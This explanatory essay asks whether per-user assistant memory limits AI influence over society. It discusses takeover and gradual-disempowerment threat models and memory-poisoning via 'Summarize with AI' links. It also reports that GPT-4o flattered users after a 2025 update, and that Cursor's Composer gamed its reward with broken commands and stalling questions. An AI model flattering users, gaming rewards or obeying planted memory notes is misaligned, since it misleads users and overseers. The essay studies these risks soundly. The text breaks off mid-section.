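# Separate assistant memories and AI influence across many users

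## How assistants store memory and who shares it

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini can carry information from one conversation into later ones, a feature called memory. For consumers, that memory normally covers one user's account, or one project inside it. An assistant with a million users therefore has roughly a million separate records, and a conversation with one user does not draw on the records of others. Some people infer that no AI system could slowly build up influence over a society through such assistants, since it would have no record of what it had already done with other users. Whether that follows depends partly on what one means by influence, and also on where the memory is stored and which sessions can write to it or read it.

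### What a model keeps after a chat

Each assistant runs on a language model, a program whose behavior comes from a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights before release, and in these products chatting does not change them. Each time a user sends a message, the provider's software combines the provider's standing instructions, the conversation so far, and the new message into one input, and the model computes a reply from it. The model itself retains nothing from the chat after the user closes it.

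An *instance* is one running copy of a model, with its own conversation. A *principal* is a person or organization that an AI system acts for. The principal is usually the user, but an employer who supplies the assistant is also one. Two instances of the same model working for different principals at the same time have identical weights and differ only in their input.

So memory has to live somewhere else. It consists of text or other records that the provider saves outside the model and puts back into the input of later sessions, and this saved material is a *memory store*. Josh Woodward, who runs the Gemini app at Google, has a homely example. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, describes standing at the counter of a tire shop and asking Gemini for the license plate number of his minivan. Gemini pulled it from a picture in his photo library. Google does not train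 the model to know the number, he explains. It trains the model to find such a number when the owner asks. (Providers do train later models on some users' chats, but that is a slower route, and it runs through weights that all users share.)

### One fact, followed from chat to chat

OpenAI's June 2026 post *Dreaming*, which announced ChatGPT's current memory system, gives the example of a user who has a work trip to Singapore in July.

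First, the system has to save the fact. ChatGPT's original memory feature, which OpenAI released in April 2024 and now calls saved memories, did this only during the conversation and only when given a strong cue, such as an explicit request to remember the trip. It could easily fail to save a passing remark.

Next, the provider's software files the note under an identifier for the user's account, and also under one for the project if the chat belongs to a project. This step matters most for the question of influence because the identifier determines which later sessions can access the note. A memory store's *scope* is the rule for whose sessions may write to it and read from it.

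Weeks later the user opens a new chat and asks for help planning a few free days after the work trip. The software checks who has signed in, searches only the records under that user's identifier, and adds what seems relevant to the input. The model then handles the added text much as if the user had typed it. In OpenAI's demonstration, the notes recorded a liking for wildlife photography, strong air conditioning and quiet dinners. ChatGPT produced a standard tour of Marina Bay, Chinatown and the hawker centers without the notes, but when given them it proposed a full day at the Mandai wildlife parks and treated the hotel's air conditioning as a hard requirement. The same weights can produce both answers, because the notes are enough to change the output.

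Picking out what is relevant is hard because a model can take in only so much text at once. In *Building Personal Intelligence*, Google's technical account of the feature Woodward was using, Venkatachary (2026) puts the limit for Gemini 3 at a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and says one person's emails and photos often exceed this by orders of magnitude. Google's solution, which he calls context packing, is to have the model search the user's data and to condense the results into its input. Some of this searching uses dense retrieval, which turns each passage into a long list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A question about dinner can then turn up a restaurant booking that never contains the word "dinner". According to OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT looks for context in a user's history when that seems likely to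 improve the answer, rather than for every reply.

A saved note about a trip goes out of date once the trip ends. In OpenAI's example, a user who flew home to California long ago asks for take-out that is still open, and ChatGPT suggests McDonald's delivery in Singapore. OpenAI addresses this with a background process it calls dreaming, which reviews a user's chat history and records what seems worth keeping, without waiting for a request. The first version arrived in April 2025, when ChatGPT became able to refer to past chats beyond its list of saved memories. The 2026 version also revises old material as time passes, so a note about going to Singapore in July becomes a note about having gone there. It now produces a prose profile under headings such as work, hobbies and travel instead of a list of facts, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*.

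ChatGPT's memory makes mistakes even for a single user. In OpenAI's own tests, reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, the 2026 system still got about one factual question in six wrong. Between the 2025 and 2026 systems, scores rose from 67.9% to 82.8% for recalling facts, from 55.3% to 71.3% for following preferences, and from 52.2% to 75.1% for staying accurate over time.

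Saved memories are stored separately from chats, so deleting the chat about Singapore does not delete a saved memory that came from it. To remove the fact, the user has to delete the chat and the saved memory, along with any file or connected email that contains it. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

### How far each product's memory reaches

ChatGPT's memory can now draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. All of this belongs to one account. A user can narrow the scope with a project, a folder for related chats and files. In August 2025 OpenAI added a project-only memory setting, which lets chats in a project draw on one another but shares nothing between them and the user's other chats. The programmer Simon Willison, in *ChatGPT release notes*, called it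 the feature he had most wanted from ChatGPT's memory.

When project-only memory is off, chats inside and outside a project can refer to each other on most plans, according to OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT*. On Enterprise and Edu plans they cannot, although ChatGPT can still use the user's saved memories in the project. Shared projects always use project-only memory, and ChatGPT can draw on every member's chats within the project.

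Claude began with stricter separation between memories, which Anthropic has since relaxed. The company introduced memory for business customers in September 2025, then extended it to Max subscribers on October 23, 2025, to Pro subscribers over the following two weeks and to free users on March 2, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). In this first version, Claude wrote a summary of the user's chats every 24 hours, left project chats out of it and kept a separate memory for each project. On July 10, 2026, Anthropic replaced the daily summary with individual entries that Claude reads and updates during the conversation. On August 25, it combined chat memory with the memory of Cowork, the part of Claude that carries out longer tasks. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes a user who plans a conference agenda in chat and then asks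 Cowork for the budget, which Cowork prepares using the headcount, city and speakers already in memory. The combined memory works only for Cowork tasks that run in the cloud, not on the user's own computer.

Anthropic seems to have loosened the separation between projects later still. *How does Claude's memory work*, an earlier version of Anthropic's help text, already covers the link with Cowork but still gives every project its own separate space. Under the current rule, described in Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, a chat in a project uses the user's general memory alongside the project's own, and chats outside projects can refer to what the project chat saves. Only the memories of other projects stay out of reach, and perhaps not entirely, since a chat outside any project could presumably draw on one project and save a note that another project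 then reads. Users who want full separation have to turn off a setting named "Use account memory."

Anthropic also sets Claude by default not to save notes on sensitive topics, including a user's health, religious beliefs and politics. This may limit Claude's influence on a user's political opinions over many months, since it would have no saved notes on them. The protection is weaker than it looks, because paid plans also let Claude search old chats when the user asks about them. This search is on by default, and Anthropic's listed exclusions from it do not include politics.

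Gemini's memory works somewhat differently, because much of it consists of things the user already kept at Google. Personal Intelligence, which Woodward announced in January 2026, connects Gemini to Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search history. It began with paying subscribers in the United States, and Google's *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people* (2026) announced its extension to free users there in March. *Google Search AI Mode adds Wallet Personal Intelligence* (Schenck, 2026) reported in November that the chatbot in Google's search engine was getting a connection to Google Wallet, with Drive and the Gemini app to follow. The same month, Google began letting users see, edit and delete a summary of what Gemini has stored about them. Officially this was for paying adults in the United States, but Keverenge found it working on a free account abroad (*Google rolls out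 Gemini Memory summary*, 2026).

The scopes, defaults and controls below are those that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe in their help pages.

| Memory | Scope | Default | Main user controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, account memory | One user's account, including connected apps | Varies with plan, region and workspace | Turn off; correct or delete items; temporary chats, which save nothing to memory |
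| ChatGPT, project-only memory | One project | Optional for private projects, compulsory for shared ones | Project settings |
| Claude, account memory | One user, across chat and cloud Cowork tasks | On for individual plans; in most organizations created since October 31, 2026 it also starts on, in older ones off | Pause or reset; edit topics; switch off for one chat; incognito chats |
| Claude, project memory | One project, with an exchange to and from account memory | Exchange on | Turn off "Use account memory" |
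| Gemini, Personal Intelligence | One personal Google account | App connections off | Choose apps; switch off for one chat; edit the memory summary |

Most changes since 2025 have widened the scope of assistants' memory to cover more of one person's life. Google added mail and photos in January 2026, Anthropic added Cowork tasks that August, and Google added a wallet that November. None of these changes lets one consumer's chats draw on a stranger's.

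### Silos, tenants and pooled state

A *silo* is a memory store whose scope is one user or one project. The software identifies users by account, so "one user" can mean several people. Venkatachary lists among Gemini's known faults that it can confuse accounts with people. A family that shares a YouTube account may find one member's tastes credited to another, and someone who buys concert tickets for a brother may get suggestions for heavy metal shows. Such a silo holds material about several people, but it still doesn't link the household to anyone outside.

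A *tenant* is one customer organization whose data a provider keeps apart from other customers' data, such as a law firm with a Claude Enterprise subscription. Belonging to the same tenant does not by itself merge employees' memories. The firm's owner account can switch Claude's memory off for everyone, but it cannot open or edit what Claude has saved about a particular employee. A firm of 5,000 people can thus contain 5,000 silos inside one tenant. *Pooled state* is stored information that sessions with several principals can both read and write. A shared ChatGPT project has it, as do some workplace products in which colleagues use one assistant together. The shared project is hard to classify because it is closed to outsiders, like a silo, but pooled among its members.

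A silo restricts sessions but not the provider, whose systems hold all the silos. OpenAI, for instance, keeps the right to make limited use of context for safety purposes in rare, high-risk situations, even for users who have turned memory off. So "the assistant doesn't know what it told other people" is accurate only in the sense that the software does not put the text of other people's sessions into the current session's input.

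Even that describes an intention. A scope rule can silo users by design, but no provider can promise that its software will never break the rule. In March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after some users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* attributes this to a bug in an open-source library that ChatGPT's servers used to connect to a database. If the software cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the connection stayed open in an unsafe state, and the next request over it could receive data meant for somebody else. The first message of a new conversation may also have appeared in another user's history if both users were active at about the same time. The same bug may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says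 a bug leaked sensitive ChatGPT user data*, the details at risk were names, email and payment addresses, card expiration dates and the last four digits of card numbers.

The episode came a year before ChatGPT had its current form of memory, and the reported leak was to people's screens, not to the model's input. A similar fault today could in principle put one user's notes into another user's session, which would be a serious breach of privacy but of little use for building influence. In the earlier leak, who saw whose data depended on accidents of timing, and the leak stopped when OpenAI patched the library, so an AI system could not have used it to keep a running account of many people. If separate memories fail to prevent slow influence across a society, leaks of this kind are unlikely to be the main reason.

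## Three ways influence can grow, and the argument from separate memories

The reasoning from separate memories to safety fits in three lines:

1. Consumer assistants keep their memories in silos.
2. An AI system can build up influence over a society only if it can draw on pooled state.
3. So no AI system can build up influence over a society through consumer assistants.

The third line follows from the first two. The first is close enough to true, apart from shared projects and software faults, so the argument depends almost entirely on the second, the pooling premise. That premise is ambiguous because "build up influence" could mean a total of many small, separate effects, an effect on one person that grows from conversation to conversation, or steering several people in light of what the others are doing. The premise is false for the total of small effects and is persuasive only for steering.

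The premise has some intuitive appeal. Someone who tried to change a town's politics by talking to its residents one at a time, but woke each morning with no memory of the day before, would not get far. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, gathers evidence that people use their memory of events they took part in to plan as well as to look back. Patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps form such memories, describe scenes with unusually little detail or coherence when psychologists ask them to imagine the future. DeChant expects AI agents with good records of their own actions to plan better too, and he lists deception among the risks this would bring. This evidence does not establish the pooling premise, because plenty of influence can occur without planning, even if a planner may well be less dangerous without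 a memory.

Influence here means an effect on what people believe, want or do. It involves intent only if an AI system produces the effect in pursuit of a goal. A speedometer that reads low, for example, can make its driver speed, but it has no intent.

### Two stories of slow loss of control

The argument matters mainly as a reply to people who fear that humans could gradually lose control to AI. In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) described one way this could happen, in two parts.

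Christiano first argues that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure. To get Bob to vote for Alice, one can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder, because no quick measurement shows success. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap. Companies, police forces and legislatures would increasingly pursue stand-ins such as profit or the number of reported crimes, and these would diverge from what people wanted. For example, a police force can reduce complaints by preventing crime or by suppressing the complaints. He thinks there may never be a clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

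He then considers AI systems that seek influence. Training tries out huge numbers of policies, or ways of behaving, and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence would also score well, because performing well is a good way to gain more responsibility. Christiano does not claim to know how often training would produce such policies. If it did, the resulting systems would at first look harmless and make themselves useful, for example by earning money for their owners or giving sensible advice on legislation. Over time, society would come to depend so heavily on automated systems that it could not recover from a correlated automation failure, his term for many of them failing together. From then on, an influence-seeking system might gain more by breaking the rules than by keeping them. Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack.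 A few systems would misbehave and make the disturbance worse, and more systems would then fail, as would people acting out of fear.

None of this requires a memory shared across users' sessions. Where measurement is the problem, the effects accumulate in companies, statistics and laws. Trial and error does require pooled information, because someone has to compare results across many people, but a company can do that in its own databases or in the next round of training even if chat memories are separate. Each influence-seeker needs some way to tell when to act, and an obvious event such as a war could serve as the signal. "Influence" here also covers more than persuasion. In the comments under the post, Christiano says that controlling the military is a central example of what he means. Software that runs an army would keep its own records, regardless of what chatbots remember about their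 users.

The story is weaker on coordination. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected in a comment on the post that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, and so would have reason to police one another. As an analogy, he said the world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup at once, but that this is unlikely unless the leaders have strong ways of coordinating. Wei Dai replied that in China's Warlord Era, many military commanders seized power for themselves without especially strong coordination. Ngo then narrowed the question to whether the systems that could cause a catastrophe, and would gain from it, could coordinate while others opposed them. He thought this would be difficult for systems about as powerful as today's companies and fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries.

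The warlords are a difficulty for the pooling premise because each commander could see for himself that central government had collapsed, and could act on it without consulting the rest. But each commander also had an army, which a chatbot lacks. The example suggests that a visible shock can prompt many separate actors to act at once, but it provides little evidence about whether chat assistants could be among them.

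*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI influence could grow without any influence-seekers. It says economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer these systems openly, by voting or choosing what to buy. Less visibly, the systems need people in order to function. A government that depends on taxes from skilled workers has a reason to educate them, and soldiers may refuse an order to attack the public they come from. Governments funded by oil revenue need their citizens less, so they can become more independent of the public.

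If AI comes to do most of the work, that dependence ends. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't. People stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes automating those jobs more attractive. Companies that profit from AI use some of the money to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws help them grow. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports its citizens out of taxes on AI profits, they have enough to live on, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

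Kulveit and colleagues state that none of this requires AI systems to seek power in a coordinated way, or even to act as agents. People and institutions following their own incentives are enough. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a taxonomy of AI risks, likewise classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. In this account, the changes build up in payrolls, tax revenue, legislation and human skills, so the process would go on much as before even if every assistant's memory were erased each night.

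The argument from separate memories therefore fails as a reply to gradual disempowerment, but that does not make gradual disempowerment likely. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues model only the feedback that makes things worse and treat the public as onlookers. He points to the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and to creative workers whose unions have gone on strike over AI. This criticism seems fair, particularly of how smoothly disempowerment proceeds in their account. But it concerns people's ability to organize, which has little to do with whether their chatbots keep separate memories.

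### Many small effects added together

*Summed influence* is the total of separate effects on many people, where no effect depends on another. Suppose every pump in a chain of gas stations delivers slightly less fuel than it shows. No pump has any record of the others, and few customers would notice, but the missing fuel across the chain adds up to tanker loads.

Say that a million people ask an assistant about some political question, and that each answer moves the person's opinion by

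b + eᵢ

where b is a lean that all the answers share and eᵢ is everything particular to person i, which may push either way. Let b be 0.01, and let the individual part be random, independent from person to person, with an average of zero and a standard deviation (its typical size) of 1. The shared lean then contributes 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000 to the total. The individual parts largely cancel out, since the sum of random pushes in both directions grows only with the square root of their number, and here it is typically about √1,000,000 × 1 = 1,000. For any one person the lean is a hundredth of the noise. For the whole million it is ten times the noise.

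No instance needs to remember anything for this to happen, and all million answers could go out in the same second. It does require a common source, which is something that acts on many silos in the same way, such as shared model weights or a system prompt (the provider's standing instructions). It doesn't require intent, because an accident of training could produce the lean. Pooled records matter more for noticing the lean than for causing it. Someone with one transcript could not see it, and an auditor would need measurements from around 40,000 users for the average lean to be twice its typical random error. The provider could assemble such a sample, but an individual user could not.

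Whether a lean of 0.01 matters depends on the decision it affects. If opinion on the question follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on the dividing line, shifting everyone by 0.01 moves about 0.4% of people across it, or 4,000 in a million. That would change the result of a referendum only if the vote were very close.

The small effects also have to point in the same direction on the scale being measured. Columbia Journalism Review reports that researchers at MIT and Penn State have found that personalization can lead chatbots to mirror a user's values or political beliefs. Such mirroring would push left-wing users further left and right-wing users further right, so much of the effect would cancel out on a left-right scale. But it could add up to a large increase in how certain people are of their views.

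The same caution applies to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. It looks for conversations that could lead people to form distorted beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. In some cases, users kept asking Claude what to write to a romantic interest and sent the result nearly word for word. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. At that rate, 100 million conversations could contain up to 100,000 of them. Many people may be worse off, but a false belief in one case and reliance on Claude for romantic messages in another don't push society in any particular direction, so the count is little evidence of summed influence.

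A defender of the pooling premise could reply that none of this builds up over time. The total rises with the number of users, but next year's million answers need not add anything to this year's. Influence grows over time only if something carries over from earlier answers to later ones.

### Effects that build on earlier ones

*Cumulative influence* is influence in which each step builds on the effect of earlier steps. For example, a child who hears every evening that she is bad at arithmetic practices less, so she is a little worse at it the next time she hears the remark. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes how this could happen with an assistant. Someone keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and plausible and breaks no rule, but the assistant learns which explanations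 the person accepts, and over many sessions the person may find it harder to consider alternatives. The paper offers this as an illustration and doesn't claim that it happens in every system. It also points out that repetition can strengthen learning.

The simplest formula for such a process is

x(t+1) = ρ·x(t) + δ

Here x(t) is how far the person has moved after t conversations, δ is the push from each new conversation, and ρ is the share of the earlier movement that survives until the next one. Advertising researchers use much the same formula for the lingering effect of commercials. If the person starts at zero and ρ is below 1, the movement after n conversations is δ(1 − ρⁿ)/(1 − ρ), which levels off at δ/(1 − ρ). The results for δ = 0.1 are as follows.

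| Share carried over (ρ) | After 1 conversation | After 5 | After 10 | After 50 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 5.0 | none |

With 90% carried over from one interval to the next, the same small push eventually has ten times the effect it has with no carry-over, and then the effect levels off. If the conversations end, half of the movement is gone after about seven more intervals. A constant push produces unlimited growth only if ρ, the fraction carried over, is at least 1.

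The assistant doesn't need to know x, because the push δ is the same every time. The value of x has to persist between conversations, but the person can be the one who carries it.

Experiments on persuasion give a rough idea of how much of a change in opinion lasts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed politics with a language model for about nine minutes on average. In the experiment with a follow-up, between 36% and 42% of the immediate change in opinion remained a month later. If the monthly ρ is 0.4, the effect of having one such conversation every month would level off at about 1.7 times the effect of a single conversation. If opinions fade smoothly, weekly conversations would raise that limit to about five times. Both figures generously assume that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, though the model will presumably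 have used its best arguments early on. A silo could reduce this drop in persuasiveness, since notes on which arguments the user has already heard would let the assistant try new ones.

A single conversation can have a sizable effect. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured an average shift of about 13 points on a 100-point scale immediately after a conversation, compared with people who had chatted about something neutral. If 40% of the shift remained after each month, the total shift from monthly conversations would level off at about 22 points, again assuming later conversations worked as well as the first.

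Changes in moral judgments may fade more slowly than changes in policy opinions. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a persuasive chat initially moved people 0.107 more on the study's index than a neutral chat did, and 0.128 more two weeks later. With only about 50 participants, this is weak evidence that the effect grew, but it shows no sign of fading.

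Habits and skills can also hold the state. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) describes a four-week study in which people judged whether information was true, sometimes with a chatbot's help. When they worked alone after using the chatbot, their accuracy fell by 7.7 percentage points per week. Some of that looks like fatigue or short-term dependence within a session. Their accuracy before using the chatbot each week fell by 3.5 points per week, which is more likely to reflect a lasting change.

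Influence on institutions fades even more slowly. Jedlička notes that British railway companies fought over the width of their tracks until Parliament settled the matter in 1846. Once the tracks and trains are in place, a choice like that carries over almost completely from year to year, whether or not anyone remembers the dispute. An assistant that nudged many companies toward one form of contract might have a similarly lasting effect.

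The state can also be stored in an assistant's own memory, and a memory limited to one user is then enough for influence to grow. In the simulations of *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), every user has a personal assistant that keeps a running average of that user's values and pulls the user back toward it. Each assistant uses only its own user's past, but the society's values could still change more slowly than they otherwise would.

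The effects of carry-over and summing across users also multiply. For the same million users, with a shared lean of 0.01 in every conversation and a ρ of 0.9, each user's average movement approaches 0.1 and the total shift approaches 100,000. If the noise in each conversation is independent, the total noise grows only to about 2,300, so the total shift goes from ten times the noise to more than forty times. Influence over a society can therefore grow over time without any instance drawing on a record of other users' conversations. But this requires a lean that stays the same for months, and a provider could remove it by changing the model.

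### Steering one person by what others do

A navigation app sends a driver down a side street because other drivers have already filled the main road. This is *coordinated influence*, in which what the app does with one person depends on the situation of others. It involves no scheming, since the app is designed only to shorten journeys. But it does need pooled state, which a printed map lacks, because the app has to combine the positions of all those cars.

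Coordination matters most when an outcome needs several people at once. Suppose a proposal passes only if five particular committee members all vote for it, and that each member's assistant has a 0.1 chance of bringing that member around. If the five chances are independent, the proposal passes with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. If one signal moves either all five members or none, and has a 0.1 chance of moving them, the proposal passes 1 time in 10. That is 10,000 times as likely, although each member's own chance is 0.1 in both cases. Anyone watching a single member would see no difference.

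The same arithmetic applies to AI safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025) examine the practice of layering safeguards on an AI system so that one can fail without disaster, and they stress that its success depends on how correlated the failures are. If five safeguards each fail a tenth of the time and their failures are independent, all five fail together once in 100,000 cases. If they share a single weakness, they can all fail together as often as once in 10 cases.

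The common signal could be a war in the news, as in Christiano's story, or a habit that all five assistants have because they run on the same weights. Neither requires a shared memory, but both produce only correlation. The signal leads five assistants to make the same recommendation on the same morning, but the fifth assistant can't learn from it that the fourth member has gone on vacation and that her deputy now has the vote. Adjusting to that takes information about the other members, and the pooling premise is strongest in this kind of case.

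The example also depends on requiring five particular people. If any five members of a 100-person assembly would do, and each has an independent 10% chance of voting yes, at least five will vote yes about 98% of the time, without any signal or shared record. Many social outcomes are more like this, because they require enough people and it hardly matters which ones.

Even when an assistant does need to know about other people, it can get the information from outside its memory store. A committee member can tell her assistant how her colleagues plan to vote, or the assistant may find the count on a public website. If several people's assistants can read that website and help to write it, one could argue that it is a kind of pooled state. That would make the pooling premise much more plausible for steering, but the first line of the argument would then no longer support the conclusion, because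 silos separate assistants' memories and don't stop assistants from sharing a website.

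## One model behind many separate memories

Different users' conversations with an AI assistant are often not independent: knowing how it treated one user helps predict how it will treat another. On April 26, 2025, OpenAI had just given ChatGPT users the same faulty update, so anyone who learned that it had flattered one of them that day would have had good reason to expect it to flatter the next, even though the two users' memory stores had nothing in common.

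Silos keep instances apart in what they know about users, but the instances stay alike in almost everything else, and a little likeness matters a great deal in large numbers. Suppose that n instances answer the same question, and that the errors in any two answers have a correlation of r (0 means that they are unrelated, 1 that they always match). The average error then varies as much as it would with only

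n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent answers. For a million instances and a correlation of just 0.01, that comes to about 100. The million conversations average out their errors no better than a hundred independent ones would.

The correlation comes from shared sources. The four that matter for consumer assistants are the model's weights, the provider's system prompt, training on many users' feedback or chats, and outsiders who get the same text saved in many people's memories. These sources differ in who controls them and how long a change takes to reach users.

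### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Any habit that training leaves in a model's weights reaches everyone who uses that version of the model. Training usually takes weeks or months, but swapping one finished version for another can take a day or two.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such swap in detail. The company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. The new version was sycophantic, or too agreeable. It flattered people, but it also confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

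OpenAI did not intend to make the model flatter users. After a model's initial training, the company adjusts it by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training software changes the weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Some invented numbers show how this can go wrong. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and 0.5 on expected user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings count for a fifth as much as the main signal, the frank reply has the higher total, 0.90 to 0.78. If they count for three fifths as much, the flattering reply does, 1.14 to 1.10. Over many prompts, this change in weighting can change how the model responds to everyone, including people who have never rated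 a reply.

OpenAI thinks several changes in the update combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The changes included fresher data and better use of memory, and each had looked beneficial alone. User ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests before launch, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-launch test for sycophancy and released the update. Asking users one at a time was a poor way to find this fault, since a flattering reply often looks fine to the person it flatters.

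By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly removed much of the bad behavior. On Monday it began restoring the older version of the model, which took around 24 hours.

The episode is strong evidence that a change to one shared model can reach many users. It is weaker evidence of influence, because OpenAI reported how the model behaved but gave no measurements of how users' beliefs or decisions changed. The reversal is only partly reassuring. OpenAI could undo the update for everyone at once because everyone shared the weights, but it caught the fault within days because the fault was obvious. A slight bias would probably not have stood out over one weekend.

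### When users' reactions change the weights

If a provider fixes a model's weights before release and leaves them alone, users' sessions cannot change them. If the provider trains on ratings, they can. Suppose a user in Ohio gives a flattering reply a thumbs-up and the provider trains on it. The rating slightly alters the weights that later produce an answer for a user in Kenya, whose own ratings may in turn affect the answers the user in Ohio gets. The two users can then influence each other's answers through the shared weights, even though the assistant keeps their memories separate.

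With ChatGPT, this exchange was slow. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year or so after its launch in May 2024, about one every ten weeks. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has cut the delay to hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how Cursor retrains its programming model, Composer, on live use. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version and turns users' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts all of the model's weights, runs automated tests for serious setbacks, and releases the new version if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so Composer can change several times a day.

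Cursor tested the method by comparing versions on real users. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the rate at which Composer's edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%. These gains are modest, but Cursor can repeat the process every few hours.

The process also produced unwanted habits. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command. Composer could therefore avoid a bad score on a hard task by issuing a broken command, and training made such commands more common. Composer also started to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Each version started from the one before, and the share of replies containing edits would have kept falling steeply if Cursor's staff had not noticed the trend and changed the reward. Composer's behavior had drifted over many versions without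 any instance remembering an earlier conversation. An assistant's influence on its users could grow in the same way if the reward happened to favor it.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks harder to get away with, because a trick that passes a benchmark is less likely to satisfy real people trying to get something done. This is plausible for code, which tends to fail visibly, but less convincing for advice or conversation, given that users' approval was part of the problem at OpenAI.

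Retraining passes on habits much better than facts about individuals. Jackson and colleagues describe the training signal as noisy and say that progress requires large batches of data, so retraining mostly preserves what many conversations had in common. It might make an assistant more inclined to recommend one kind of product to everybody, but it would be a poor way to pass along news about one committee member. Frequent retraining therefore undermines the argument that separate memories limit how much influence can build up over time, but it does much less to make coordinated influence possible.

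### Instructions at the start of every conversation

A system prompt is text, so a provider can rewrite it for everyone without any training, and the change can take effect with each user's next message. OpenAI used this speed to reduce harm on that Sunday night, but a provider could also use it to cause harm. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or sinus treatments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites the episode to illustrate the fear that companies could steer millions of users by changing a chatbot's prompt or training.

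A difference in instructions may affect users even when nobody intended it as manipulation. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. For one group, the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. On the first day it had nothing to remember, yet this group was already less inclined to take its advice than the group without memory, by about a third of a standard deviation. Only one of the two system prompts contained guidance on personalizing replies, and Akbulut and colleagues think this may explain the gap.

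A provider can also influence people by leaving things out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI suppliers can choose which positions their models will argue for. If both sides in a dispute rely on the same assistant and it argues well for only one of them, that side has an advantage even though both have equal access.

### The same note in many memories

An outsider can't edit a provider's weights or system prompt, but may be able to get the same sentence into many users' separate memories. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to do this through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found 50 different such requests from 31 companies, in links that had passed through email. All were real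 businesses, and some offered health or financial advice.

If an assistant saves the note, it may later recommend the company because the note looks like the user's own preference. The note may go unused for weeks until the user asks a relevant question. The users' memories remain separate, but their contents now overlap.

Microsoft's figures count attempts, so they don't show how many people clicked or how often an assistant followed the instructions. Success varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviors. A company using this method can see whether more customers arrive, but it can't read the memories it has tried to change or tailor the note to each person's situation. But cleanup may be harder than it was for OpenAI in April 2025, because someone has to find and remove the note from every affected memory.

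### How much a conversation changes opinions

One model can reach a whole population and still have little influence if each conversation barely changes anyone's views. Large experiments have measured how much an AI can change people's views when it argues openly for a position.

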